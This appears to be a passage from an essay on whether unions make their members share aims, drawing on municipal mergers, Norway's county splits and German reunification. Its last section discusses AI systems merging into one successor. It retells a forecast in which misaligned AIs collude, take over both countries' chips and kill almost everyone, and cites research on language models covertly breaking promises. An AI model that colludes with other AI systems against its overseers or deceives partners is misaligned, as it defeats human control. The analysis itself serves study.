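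The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. In an earlier draft, Jordahl and Liang (2006) attributed the whole increase in debt to the coming mergers. But in the same draft, debt per person rose by 27.7 kronor in the municipalities about to merge and by 37.7 kronor in those that were not. The unchanged municipalities were about four times as large and considerably richer, so they could afford to borrow more. The finding therefore depends on how well the statistical adjustments account for these differences.

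Sweden merged its municipalities again between 1969 and 1974. In *Do merging local governments free ride on their counterparts*, Tyrefors (2009) found an effect on debt that he called economically large. According to Jordahl and Liang's account of an early version, the municipalities that would make up a small part of the merged one increased their debt the most, as the law of 1/n predicts. Jordahl and Liang doubted that Tyrefors had accounted for everything that influenced which municipalities merged, partly because the later mergers had begun as voluntary.

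Finland's mergers of the late 2000s also support the law of 1/n. Saarimaa and Tukiainen found in *Common Pool Problems in Voluntary Municipal Mergers* that the municipalities with the most to gain from sharing their bills increased their debt the most and used up more of their cash. They spent the money mostly on investment and day-to-day costs. These councils had merged voluntarily, so consent to a union did not stop them from exploiting their partners.

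The disagreement over the law of 1/n affects what we can infer about loyalty from the borrowing. A council that borrows in proportion to the share its partners will repay is acting on a financial calculation, while one that borrows regardless of its share may just want to build something for its own people while it still can. In both cases, the council puts its present residents ahead of the future municipality.

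Governments can limit overspending by municipalities that are about to merge. Before its 2007 mergers, Denmark required municipalities to get ministers' approval for loans, froze local taxes and made municipalities deposit their spare cash with the state. Norway's government proposed limits on borrowing in May 2014 but dropped them that September, after municipalities protested and the government began to fear that few would volunteer to merge. Overspending before the mergers was significantly higher in Norway, although Danish municipalities also found ways to spend.

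Some councils don't spend at their partners' expense before a merger, even when they could. Swianiewicz and Szmigiel-Rawska (2021), in *Why some local governments choose not to free-ride when undergoing boundary reform*, studied two voluntary mergers in Poland to find out why. In South Africa, municipalities borrowed less before their mergers. A council that expects to work with its neighbours for decades may not want to start by leaving them with its costs, and the partners can also watch each other's spending.

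### Voting for the old town

Finland's elections give an unusually direct measure of loyalty after a merger, because each voter must choose one named candidate. Saarimaa and Tukiainen (2015), in *Local Representation and Strategic Voting*, compared the municipal elections of October 2004 and October 2008. Between the two elections, 130 municipalities agreed to form 47 larger ones. Polling districts mostly stayed the same, so Saarimaa and Tukiainen could see how the people of each old town voted after the merger.

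If everyone had voted as they did in 2004, 20 of the 120 towns in the study would have won no seats on the merged council. Merging also gave voters in the smaller towns far more candidates to choose from. In a town that could expect a fifth of the seats, the number rose from about 72 to about 265. If voters hadn't cared where a candidate lived, some would have found one who suited them better in another town, and their own town's votes would have been spread across more candidates.

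Voters in the towns most at risk of losing their seats concentrated their votes on a few local candidates. In towns that could expect no seats, the most popular candidate's share of the vote rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points. In the third of towns with the worst prospects, the most popular candidate had averaged only 7.4 percent in 2004. Towns that expected to keep most of their seats had no such rise.

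Concentrating votes on a few local candidates makes sense as a tactic. Suppose a candidate needs 150 votes to win a seat, and a small town's 600 voters divide evenly among ten local candidates. Each gets 60 votes and nobody wins. If the voters divide evenly among only four, all four win. Of the 20 Finnish towns that could expect no seats, 19 won at least one, and the 20 towns averaged almost three each.

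Votes also became more concentrated among local candidates who had stood in both elections. Voters already knew these candidates, which suggests that familiarity wasn't the only reason for supporting local people. The most popular candidate came from another of the old towns in just 3 of the 120 places. Like the camps in merged companies, these voters wanted their own side's people in office.

It is less clear that they were loyal to the old town itself. The concentration of votes depended heavily on how much farther the typical resident lived from the centre of the largest town than from their own. One merger of ten municipalities illustrates this:

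| Old municipality | Seats expected on 2004 votes | Extra distance to the largest town's centre | Rise in the top candidate's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (the largest) | 60% | 0 km | 0.3 points |
| B | None | 15.0 km | 7.9 points |
| C | None | 18.3 km | 9.2 points |
| D | None | 30.5 km | 28.7 points |

Across all the mergers, every extra 10 kilometres added about 5 percentage points to the top candidate's share of the vote. Where the extra distance was close to zero, votes did not become more concentrated, even in towns that could expect to lose all their seats. If attachment to the old town were the main reason people voted locally, votes should have become more concentrated there too. People seem to have voted locally mainly because they expected the merged council to move schools and clinics to the largest town, and wanted someone to defend the ones nearby.

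The comparison covers only the first election after the mergers were agreed, so it can't show whether voters later lost interest in where a candidate lived.

### Where the jobs went

Voters in remote towns had good reason to worry. *Political representation and effects of municipal mergers* (Harjunen, Saarimaa and Tukiainen, 2019) found that the Finnish mergers had no effect on total municipal spending after eight years, but that small municipalities with few councillors lost many of their public jobs.

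In a 2017 working paper, Harjunen and colleagues estimated what would have happened without 29 Finnish municipal mergers from 2009. They listed 7,965 groups of neighbouring municipalities that could have merged but hadn't, and compared each real merger with the five groups that most resembled it. They counted jobs within the old boundaries, using data that divide Finland into squares 250 metres wide.

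Health and social care jobs per resident fell by almost a third between 2007 and 2009 in the municipalities with the weakest representation, which averaged 6.4 percent of the seats in the merged council. Across all the merged municipalities, the number of these jobs fell by only 0.2 percent, from 74,479 to 74,329. The jobs had mostly moved to the places with more councillors. Administrative jobs moved in the same direction, but school jobs soon recovered. The gap in health and administrative jobs was still there in 2014, when the data end.

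The total may have stayed stable because the government had promised that merged municipalities would not lay off permanent staff for five years, but they could still move a nurse from a village clinic to a larger one. House prices also began to diverge, which suggests that people thought services in the weaker municipalities had become worse. But house sales were so rare in the smallest places that the comparison includes only four municipalities from the group with the weakest representation.

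Political favouritism is an obvious explanation for why health jobs tended to go to the old towns with more councillors. Finnish councils seldom have fixed coalitions, so councillors from the same old town can vote together across party lines. But a planner with no loyalty to any town might also replace several small clinics with a large one near most of the residents. When Harjunen and colleagues allowed for each municipality's population, representation still predicted where health jobs went. This makes it less likely that councils were simply closing facilities in small places. It doesn't rule out impartial planning, because a planner would consider a town's size relative to its partners, and a town with few councillors is nearly always much smaller than the town it joined.

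The old towns' shares of council seats changed little between the 2008 election and the second election after the mergers, in 2012 (the correlation was 0.98). The towns' relative sizes had also hardly changed, so this doesn't prove that old loyalties had lasted. The shares might have stayed much the same even if voters had begun to forget the old boundaries.

Some residents responded to mergers by voting less. The Finnish state research institute VATT reports in *Municipal mergers decreased voter turnout* that turnout fell most in the merged municipalities where people felt they had lost the most political influence. The underlying study, *Effects of Municipal Mergers on Voter Turnout* (Lapointe, Saarimaa and Tukiainen, 2018), also describes Danish research that found that trust in local politicians and satisfaction with local democracy were lower after mergers. So a merged council may meet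 little resistance from a small town partly because some of its people have stopped taking part.

### A narrow kind of disagreement

Finnish towns that merged wanted much the same things. Votes did not become more concentrated where the old towns had favoured different parties, tax rates or levels of spending. They did where incomes differed, but that effect vanished once Saarimaa and Tukiainen accounted for distance. Most people wanted a good clinic but disagreed about where to put it. Town mergers can therefore show how hard it is to divide money and services after a union, but little about parties whose aims conflict more deeply, such as the Protestant and Catholic cantons in Switzerland.

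Because the state enforces these mergers, a merged municipality also keeps acting as one whether or not its residents have accepted the merger. Cases where the state later reversed its decision help show whether they have.

### Norway's counties split again

Norway's parliament decided in 2017 to merge many of the country's counties, the level of government above municipalities. In January 2020, Østfold, Akershus and Buskerud became Viken, a county of about 1.2 million people that surrounded Oslo without including it. In the far north, Troms and Finnmark became Troms og Finnmark, which was larger in area than the Republic of Ireland but had fewer than 250,000 people.

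Finnmark had less than a third of the new county's population. In an advisory referendum in May 2018, 87 percent of its voters opposed the merger, on a turnout of about 58 percent, but the government went ahead with it. Many voters feared that power would move to Tromsø, the largest city in Troms and a long day's drive from eastern Finnmark. They also thought Finnmark had its own history and interests.

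The parties that took control of Viken county after its first election, in 2019, had agreed to work to dissolve it. They ran its schools, roads and buses in the meantime, so it could act as one county while its leaders were trying to end it.

After the September 2021 national election, the Labour and Centre parties formed a government and offered to let counties that had been merged against their will separate again. The councils of Viken, Troms og Finnmark, and Vestfold og Telemark applied. The government argued that the merged counties were too large and lacked local support, while opponents objected to the cost and disruption of another reorganisation. Parliament approved the splits in June 2022, and the old counties returned on January 1, 2024.

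The reversal is good evidence that four years under one council did not make people accept a county they had never wanted. The reversal also depended on national politics. The Centre Party had campaigned for years against moving power away from rural areas, and if its side had lost the 2021 election, Viken would probably still exist. Four other counties created by mergers in 2018 and 2020 have stayed together, including Trøndelag, whose two old counties had asked to merge.

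Norway's municipal mergers have proved more durable than its county mergers. Haram left the municipality of Ålesund on the same day the counties split, but that raised the number of municipalities only from 356 to 357. Many of the municipal mergers were voluntary, and the government did not offer all the others the same terms for leaving.

Montreal shows what can happen when many merged towns get to choose at once whether to leave. In 2002 the provincial government of Quebec merged all 28 municipalities on the island of Montreal into one city. In June 2004 a new provincial government let the former municipalities vote on leaving, and 15 of them became separate again in 2006. They still had to share the cost of major services such as the police, so they did not regain all their old independence.

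The great majority of Sweden's municipal mergers have lasted more than fifty years, long enough that most people who remember the old councils at work are past retirement age. The country had fewer than 280 municipalities when its last reform ended in 1974. It has 290 today, mostly because a dozen or so areas have since broken away, as Knivsta did from Uppsala in 2003. A split needs the government's approval, so other areas may have wanted to leave and failed.

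## Do the members of a lasting union come to want the same things?

Most of Sweden's merged municipalities are still together, but this does not show whether villagers and townspeople now agree about where the clinics should be. To find out whether a union has led its members to want the same things, researchers have to ask them the same questions for decades. They have done this most thoroughly in Germany, which reunited in 1990 after 45 years of division.

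Even a survey that finds agreement may not show that anyone's aims have changed. Suppose the ferry managers in the merged railway and ferry company all wanted more money for ships at first, and twenty years later everyone running the ferries is content to spend most of the company's money on track. The original managers may have changed their minds. They may also have retired and left the ferries to younger people who had only ever worked for the merged company, or they may have resigned in disgust or lost their say over the budget.

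Persuading people can take only a few years. Replacing one generation with another takes much longer, and it works only if the young don't inherit their elders' views. When dissenters leave or lose power, agreement can appear at once, but the dissenters still have the same aims. In Duchin and colleagues' study, employees who left politically mixed mergers made their companies more alike by leaving.

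### What Germans wanted from the state

East Germany's communist government kept incomes unusually equal. In 1988, graduates there took home 15 percent more than manual workers, compared with 70 percent more in West Germany. In October 1990 East Germany joined the West German state and adopted its political and economic system. This was closer to an absorption than a compromise, though most East Germans had voted for parties that supported unification.

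In *Good-Bye Lenin (Or Not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) asked whether life under the two systems had changed what people wanted from government. They used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for people's financial security in five areas: unemployment, illness, old age, families, and the need for nursing care. The answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces". Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for state provision. They classified people by where they had lived before reunification, so an East German who had since moved to Munich still counted as East German.

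East Germans were more likely to support state provision in all five areas, even after the researchers accounted for income, education, occupation and family circumstances. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) later estimated the 1997 gap at between 14.8 and 17.8 percentage points. The gap was widest among older people. East Germans were also more inclined to think that social conditions decide how well a person does in life.

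The gap had narrowed by 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at that rate it would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. In a draft of the paper, *Good bye Lenin (or not?)* (2006), they attributed about two-thirds of the narrowing to individuals changing their minds and the rest to younger people replacing older ones. This was encouraging evidence that a union can change what its members want fairly quickly.

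### Were the two sides ever alike?

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln treated the division of Germany as a kind of experiment, because the Allies had split one population for reasons unrelated to its opinions. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, objected that the two populations already differed before the division. Many social and economic statistics from before the Second World War show differences between the two sides of the later border. The war and the occupying armies then affected the two sides differently. About a fifth of the East's population also fled to the West before the East German government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and those who left differed from those who stayed.

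Migration alone could create a gap in opinion between East and West, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose that 20 million people lived in the East and 50 million in the West, and that half of each population wanted a strong state. If 4 million easterners moved west and all of them wanted less government, support for a strong state would rise to 62.5 percent in the East and fall to 46 percent in the West, a gap about as large as the one in the 1997 survey. That case is extreme, because many people left to join relatives or earn more money. If two-thirds of the migrants had wanted less government, the gap would be only about 5 points.

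Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln anticipated part of this objection. They argued that if migration had merely sorted people with fixed opinions, each person's views would have stayed the same after reunification, but the views of the same individuals converged. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln add that the gap is larger among people who spent longer under the two systems. This second argument is weaker, because those people are also the oldest, and so the most likely to have grown up with any regional differences that existed before 1945.

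The objection therefore weakens the claim that communism caused the whole gap, but it has less bearing on whether reunification closed it. If some of the differences do predate the war, they survived the 74 years from 1871 to 1945, when both regions belonged to a single German state. That would be a reason to doubt that the rest will disappear within a generation or two.

### Has the forecast held?

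Interviewers asked the same questions again in 2017. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans still wanted more from the state than West Germans did, and that the two groups were converging much more slowly than before. On the question about illness, the gap fell from 17.8 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, but only to 9.8 by 2017. It would have closed by about 2011 if the earlier rate had continued, but at the rate since 2002 it will last until 2115.

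The researchers expected the gap between East and West Germans on unemployment to close by 2025. The same calculation gives 2161 for old age and 2225 for nursing care. These later dates show only that the gap had almost stopped shrinking and are not literal forecasts. The two groups also differed on state provision for families, which 48 percent of East Germans and 35 percent of West Germans supported in 2017.

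The slowdown occurred mainly because individuals had stopped moving closer in their views. Among the 2,327 people Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln followed across all three survey years, the gap over unemployment fell by only 0.5 points between 2002 and 2017, compared with 6.8 points in the full sample. Most of the remaining decline came from younger Germans replacing older ones. Much of the change in individual views seems to have happened in the first dozen years after reunification.

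One possible reason is that the people who were easiest to persuade had already changed their minds. In 2018 the survey's interviewers asked East Germans about their lives under communism. The researchers classed 20 percent as supporters of the old regime, because they had belonged to the ruling party or worked in sensitive public jobs, and 22 percent as opponents, because they had joined the protests of 1989 and 1990. The opponents tended to converge with West Germans earlier than the others did. But in 1997 even the opponents wanted more state provision than West Germans did, which suggests that people could reject the regime and still keep some of its assumptions.

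Generational replacement may also do less to bring views together than the forecast assumed. Among about 870 people born between 1990 and 1999, none of whom had lived under communism, those with at least one East German parent were more likely to support state provision for families and the elderly. Being born in the East made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for where the parents came from, and young people's views closely followed their parents'. But most people born in the East have eastern parents, so it is hard to separate the influence of parents from that of place in a sample this small.

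Some of the convergence between East and West Germans may have come from jobs becoming easier to find rather than from a change in values. Support for state provision is higher where unemployment is higher. Once Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln accounted for this, the gap grew between 2002 and 2017 in four of the five areas. If falling unemployment did bring the two groups closer, another recession could move them apart.

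West Germans also moved towards the position East Germans already held, as their support for state provision rose in all five areas between 1997 and 2017. Griaznova (2025), in *How much does culture matter for preferences for redistribution?*, points out that comparing East and West can't easily show who influenced whom. She therefore studied immigrants in West Germany, who were too few to change the majority's views much. Polish immigrants soon came to resemble West Germans, but partly because people who choose to move for work tend to want less from the state already. Immigrants from Russia and Kazakhstan, most of whom were ethnic Germans with a legal right to settle, adapted more slowly and in some areas moved further from West German views.

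Other measures give different results. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln cite an analysis of an international survey that found rapid convergence by 2006, with no gap among younger people. They also cite laboratory experiments in which eastern and western students showed no convergence in solidarity, cooperation or fairness.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln's forecast assumed the gap would close at a constant speed, but the speed fell. Their forecast period runs until 2042 if we count from 2002, so the gap could still close in time. In the figures up to 2017, though, the forecast has held for one area out of five.

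### How the East votes

The old East and the old West also vote differently. In the federal election of February 23, 2025, Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party that campaigns mainly against immigration, came second with 20.8 percent of the vote. It came first in all five eastern states outside Berlin, according to the Belgian broadcaster BRF. The table compares one of them, Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, with the two western states it borders. The figures come from the official results, Die Bundeswahlleiterin's *Wahl zum 21. Deutschen Bundestag am 23. Februar 2025* (2025).

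| | AfD vote, 2021 | AfD vote, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mecklenburg-Vorpommern (East) | 18.0% | 35.0% |
| Schleswig-Holstein (West) | 6.8% | 16.3% |
| Lower Saxony (West) | 7.4% | 17.8% |
| Germany | 10.4% | 20.8% |

The party's share of the vote has risen in both East and West and is still higher in the East. Whether the two regions are converging depends on the measure. The gap between Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and Schleswig-Holstein widened from 11.2 to 18.7 points, but the ratio between the party's shares in the two states fell from 2.6 to 2.1. The party also won two and a half times as many votes in Lower Saxony as in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, because Lower Saxony has far more people.

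Votes for the AfD are weak evidence of whether people want the state to pay for nursing care. Votes for Die Linke and the Sahra Wagenknecht Alliance, the two parties furthest to the left on economic policy, are somewhat more relevant. Together they won 22.6 percent in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern and 11.2 percent in Schleswig-Holstein. But they also won about 19 percent in the western cities of Hamburg and Bremen, so this is not simply an eastern preference.

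Trust may explain more of the AfD's lead in the East. *How to explain the German East–West divide*, a paper on the party's voters, reports from earlier research that easterners and westerners no longer differ over whether democracy is legitimate in general. But East Germans are less satisfied with how it works in practice and trust state institutions less. Researchers commonly attribute this to a feeling among East Germans that the West has disadvantaged them as a group.

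That feeling has some basis. DW's *German reunification* (2026) describes a study that found that gaps between East and West in wealth and leadership positions persist 36 years after reunification, and that a new East German identity has grown. Yet few East Germans seem to want their old state back, and no large party in the East campaigns to leave. In early October, ARD's *Ostdeutsche sehen durch Wiedervereinigung eher Vor- als Nachteile* (2026) reported a poll in which East Germans saw more advantages than disadvantages in reunification.

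People can therefore accept a union without agreeing on what it should do. Germans broadly agree that they want to stay together, but they agree less about what they want their government to provide. Agreement on staying together may be enough to make a state last without force. But the successor that Dai described would also need agreement on what to do, because it would have only one set of aims.

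### Mixed villages in Indonesia

Most East Germans still live in the East, mainly among other East Germans. Indonesia's government mixed people much more thoroughly. Between 1979 and 1988 it moved two million people, largely from crowded islands such as Java and Bali, into hundreds of new communities. Settlers had little control over which village they went to, so it was largely chance whether a village ended up with many ethnic groups or only two or three.

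In *Unity in Diversity?* (2019), Bazzi, Gaduh and colleagues used these differences to study what helps people form a common identity. They looked at whether families spoke the national language at home, whether people married outside their ethnic group, and what names parents gave their children. Indonesia's leaders had deliberately chosen a national language that was the mother tongue of only about 5 percent of the population (Marginal Revolution, *E Pluribus Unum*, 2023), so a family that speaks it at home has usually given up another language.

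People integrated more in villages with many small groups. Where there were a few large groups, they became more attached to their own group and integrated less. Two standard measures help distinguish these kinds of village. Fractionalisation is the chance that two residents picked at random belong to different groups. Polarisation is highest when two groups of equal size face each other. If s is each group's share of the village, the usual formulas are

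fractionalisation = 1 − Σs²

polarisation = 4 × Σs²(1 − s)

| Village | Fractionalisation | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten groups of 10% | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Four groups of 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Two groups of 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the village with ten groups, a shopkeeper who speaks only her own language can serve just a tenth of the customers, so everyone has a reason to use Indonesian. In the village with two groups, she can make a living from her own half, and everybody knows who the rivals are. The ethnic mix had weaker effects where the groups lived in separate parts of the village, which suggests that people have to meet as neighbours for the mix to matter much. Trust, public services and ethnic conflict followed similar patterns.

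The Indonesian results are evidence of persuasion in a broad sense, because adults changed the language they used at home. They are also evidence of generational replacement, because the children of mixed marriages grow up in families that don't belong to just one group. But the results concern identity more than aims, and neighbours who both speak Indonesian may still disagree about taxes.

The results also fit the record of other unions. Anderson found that ethnic federations did better when they divided their largest group among several regions, and US Airways had two groups of pilots who fought for years. Most corporate mergers join two companies, the arrangement that did worst in the villages. Reunited Germany also consists mainly of two groups, living mostly apart, so the Indonesian evidence suggests it would integrate slowly.

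### Pressure in Alsace and Lorraine

A government may try to impose a common identity quickly, as France and Germany both did in Alsace and Lorraine. Germany annexed Alsace and part of Lorraine in 1871, France recovered them in 1918, and Germany occupied them again from 1940. After 1918, French officials issued identity cards that graded people by ancestry, and expelled many they classed as German. During the Second World War, Germany suppressed the French language and forced local men into its army.

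In *The Origins of Common Identity* (2022), Dehdari and Gehring studied the long-term effects of Germany's annexation. The 1871 border ran through Lorraine, so they could compare municipalities just inside the annexed area with those just outside it. This method, a regression discontinuity design, assumes that places close to the line were much alike before Germany drew it. If attitudes now change abruptly at the former border, the history of the annexed side is a likely cause.

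People on the formerly annexed side had a stronger regional identity and wanted more decisions made in the region. This showed, for example, in the 1969 referendum on giving French regions more power, half a century after France had recovered the area and nearly 25 years after the last occupation. Dehdari and Gehring interpret the difference as a reaction to repression by both states. In their view, the repression strengthened the regional loyalty it was meant to weaken, and later generations kept that loyalty.

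Repression is not the only difference between the two sides, however. The formerly annexed area still has its own laws on matters such as church funding and health insurance, which France let it keep after 1918. These laws may regularly remind people that their region is different. As in Scotland, separate institutions could have helped preserve a separate identity. If so, France's concessions may have had some of the same effect as its repression.

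Indonesia also used pressure by making schools teach in the national language. But Indonesian belonged to none of the large ethnic groups, whereas French and German each belonged to one side in a long conflict. People may accept a common standard more easily if adopting it doesn't mean that another group has won.

### Lasting without agreement

A union can last for generations even if its members never agree. As in de Figueiredo and Weingast's model, members stay as long as leaving would cost them more than they would gain. Suppose separation would cost each person in a region 10,000 euros, through a new currency, border delays and a quarrel over the national debt. At an interest rate of 5 percent, leaving pays only if each person would gain more than 500 euros a year from the region setting its own policies.

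The region's people would stay whether the yearly gain from leaving were 50 euros or 450. Someone who sees only that the region remains in the union therefore can't tell near-complete agreement from serious discontent. The cost of leaving also tends to rise as people marry across the old border, build up pensions in a common system and plan their businesses around a common market, so a union can become more durable while its members agree less. For example, nobody could have predicted from the age of Scotland's union with England how many Scots would vote to leave it in 2014.

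Disagreement can also be hidden when dissenters lose power. After most black southerners lost the vote in the decades following the American Civil War, there was less disagreement in the country's politics than among its people. Surveys in which everyone answers the same question, like the German one, are a better guide to whether people agree than the absence of open conflict, because they include people with little say in politics.

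### How agreement fades

Agreement can also fade in a state that began with much of it. Belgium broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, when Catholics and liberals united against a Dutch king they both disliked. French was the language of the elite in both the north and the south. Once the threat from the Netherlands had passed, Dutch speakers in the north increasingly demanded equal treatment. After the Second World War, the French-speaking south lost much of its coal and steel industry while the north grew richer, so the two regions also came to want different economic policies. Between 1968 and 1978, each of the three main parties split into a Dutch-speaking and a French-speaking party.

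Neither half of Belgium had to change its character for this to happen. The aim that had united them was out of date, and they disagreed on new questions in a way that followed an existing division. Something similar happened in the United States before the Civil War, as northern states abolished slavery while cotton made it more profitable in the South.

Uniting can itself create disagreement. The German survey first included questions about state provision in 1997, seven years after reunification. By then many East Germans had lost their jobs as the government sold off state companies, while most West Germans had experienced nothing comparable. Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln acknowledge that people's views may reflect those years as well as communism. If so, part of the gap that has been closing since 1997 opened only after reunification.

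## Which of these obstacles would AI systems face?

Dai argues that AI systems could inspect each other's goals and agree to share the same goals from then on. People can't do either, so West Germans couldn't look inside East Germans' minds to see what they wanted from the state, and the two groups couldn't simply agree to want the same thing. If Dai is right, a human union that failed because of these limits is weak evidence about AI. But most of the obstacles in the human cases are partly ones that any agents would face.

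| Obstacle and human case | What comes from being human | What any agents would face | What AI systems would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden aims (Daimler and Chrysler) | Nobody can open a brain to inspection | A party may gain by hiding what it wants | A check on goals that works even on a stronger partner |
| Promises that don't bind (US Airways) | Anger and pride | Breaking a promise may pay later | An enforcer, or nobody left to break the promise |
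| Members living on (Mizuho) | Loyalty, and careers that last decades | Surviving parties keep their old aims | Removal of both originals and their copies |
| Power of exit (Jamaica) | Very little | A party with its own resources can leave | Transfer of all resources |
| Clashing habits (the office pictures) | Slow learning, and blaming the newcomer | Parties that learned separately use signals differently | Common conventions, and time to test them |
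| Unforeseen situations (Spain and Portugal) | Short lives and limited foresight | No agreement covers everything | A goal that gives acceptable answers in new cases |

### A successor built in stages

*AI 2027* contains a fairly detailed account of how AI systems might get past most of these obstacles. In one of its two endings, an American system called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 are more capable than people and have goals their makers never intended. Their goals differ, but neither wants a war. In 2029 they propose that a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replace them both. The two governments think it will want America and China to flourish, but it pursues a compromise between the AI systems' own goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

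Under the plan, the two AI systems first design the successor together. The forecasters consider this impossible today but expect it to be easy once somebody knows how to choose a superintelligence's goals, because a system that can follow a company's written specification could follow a treaty instead. The successor then gradually takes over the chips on both sides, while each side watches the other. The forecasters expect this to remain tricky but argue that neither side would have to trust the other.

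Suppose each side has 100 datacentres, and the successor runs 30 on each side when one side breaks the agreement. The defector has only 70 left, and it has to fight its rival's 100 as well as the 30 at home that now defend the treaty. Either side could hide some datacentres, but that is risky too, because the successor will search for them once it runs most of that country's chips.

| Share replaced on each side | Defector's datacentres against the rest | The same, if the successor secretly serves the defector |
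|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 against 100 | 100 against 100 |
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 110 against 90 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 130 against 70 |
| 50% | 50 against 150 | 150 against 50 |

This is better than ordinary disarmament. A country that scraps 30 of its 100 tanks before its rival scraps any will face 100 tanks with 70. But a side that has replaced 30 datacentres can still count on them, because they will fight whoever breaks the treaty. No human union has had forces like these. The soldiers Olivares demanded from Portugal, for example, would still have been Portuguese, with families in Portugal.

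The last column of the table shows the plan's weakness. If one side has secretly built its own interests into the successor, the numbers in that column swap, and the honest side grows weaker with every datacentre it hands over. Chrysler agreed to a merger of equals with a partner whose chairman later said he had never wanted one. Two AI systems would need to rule out this kind of deception before they replaced anything.

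### Can one AI check another's goals?

Dai's original formula requires goals that somebody can read and average. When Dai restated the argument in 2019, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that advanced systems may not have such explicit goals. Even if a system behaves as though it were maximising something, its goal may be encoded in a neural network in a form that is hard to extract.

Dai replied that the systems wouldn't have to write their goals down. They might isolate the parts of each network that encode its goals, and build a successor that maximises a weighted average of their outputs. He conceded that they would probably also need to look inside those parts to choose the weights. One reason is that the scale of each network's scores is arbitrary. If one network scores outcomes from 0 to 1,000 and the other from 0 to 10, a successor that weights them equally would pursue the first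 network's goals almost exclusively.

Dai expected systems with separable goals to outcompete any whose goals were too entangled with the rest of the system to isolate, because systems with separable goals could merge. This is plausible only if merging is worth more than what a system loses by keeping its goals separable, and nobody knows whether it is.

In a later discussion, Dai offered a version that doesn't require explicit goals. Two systems could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise, somewhat as two people raise children together. He thought this would be much easier for AI systems than the human equivalent. This is his best answer to Ngo, since AI developers already build systems without being able to write down the goals those systems end up with. But those goals aren't always the ones the developers intended, as parents also find with their children.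 The two AI systems would have to solve this problem better than people have so far.

Gatlen Culp, in a response to the forecast, doubts that they could do so in time. He gives a 7.4 percent chance that the American system could learn to control a successor's goals within a month, as happens in the story. He thinks a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, and gives about a 90 percent chance that extracting Agent-5's values accurately would take the system more than a year. Culp says these figures are intuition, so they are not evidence. The time limit still matters, because a stronger rival might appear while the two systems are checking each other.

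Culp's other objection seems more serious. If Agent-5 is much more capable than its Chinese partner, the weaker system may be unable to tell whether their joint design contains a trap. Suppose the weaker system expects to get 10 from fighting, 20 from an honest merger and nothing from a rigged one. It will merge only if it thinks the chance that the merger is honest is above 50 percent. If it thinks the chance is 40 percent, it will demand at least 25 from an honest merger, which the stronger system may refuse to offer even if it is honest. Dai thought two systems could check a new successor more easily than they could check each other, but that may not be true when only one of them understands the design.

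Simple programs can already inspect each other. Researchers study this in open-source games, where each player submits a program that can read its opponent's code before choosing a move. In a 2013 tournament of this kind, analysing an opponent's program proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026). Language models have since done better. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), they wrote programs that parsed an opponent's code and adapted to it.

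*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs, mostly written by AI agents, about programs that read each other's source code. One program bases its choice on whether it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Others handle partial transparency by weighing several guesses about the opponent's program. These results show that mutual inspection can replace trust between programs, but not how to inspect a neural network, whose code reveals little about its goals. One sceptic thought reading an AI's source code would help about as much as people looking at each other's brain scans.

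### A war that one side would probably win

Two AI systems might be unable to keep an agreement even if they could read each other's goals perfectly. Another participant in the 2019 discussion argued that rational parties who agree on who would win a war can settle on those terms and save the cost of fighting. Dai answered with an example in which country A has a 90% chance of conquering country B in a war that would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could instead roll a ten-sided die, with A taking over B on nine of the numbers. B would face the same risk as in a war, and both countries would save that money.

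But suppose B wins the roll. A's army is as strong as it was that morning, so A attacks anyway and probably wins. The chance that A takes over B is now

0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99

so B would have been safer refusing to roll. B might instead surrender in return for a payment that reflects its one-in-ten chance of winning. Once A is in charge, though, it can take the payment back. The two countries know the odds and have nothing to hide from each other, and they may still fight because neither can bind A's later conduct.

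The pilots at US Airways had much the same problem. Both groups agreed to arbitration, and the East pilots lost but kept their majority of votes. This obstacle has little to do with human biology, and it doesn't go away if each AI system is loyal to the people it serves. Stefan Torges argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021) that aligning the systems does not sufficiently address the risk of a catastrophic failure to bargain.

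Culp found the same problem with a cruder bargain. Suppose that if two AI systems fight, there is a 50 percent chance that both are destroyed, a 40 percent chance that the stronger wins and a 10 percent chance that the weaker wins. They could instead hold a lottery to decide which one is deleted, with an 80 percent chance that it is the weaker system and a 20 percent chance that it is the stronger. This would double each system's chance of survival. But somebody would have to delete the loser, and Culp could not think of a way to guarantee this without a third party more powerful than both systems.

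In Dai's example, the two countries would merge by handing their armies to a successor before the die roll, and the successor would carry out the result. This is attractive because neither country would have an army to attack the other with after the roll. They would have to keep their promise only until the transfer was complete, instead of forever.

Experiments with current AI systems suggest that they often break promises that nobody enforces. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models in six standard games. The researchers told each model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then let it choose its move in private. On average, the models broke their promise in 56.6 percent of scenarios. For most models, the written reasoning usually showed no awareness of breaking a promise, so a partner who read it would often have had no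 warning. However, the researchers had assigned the promises, and a model may be less likely to keep a promise it didn't make.

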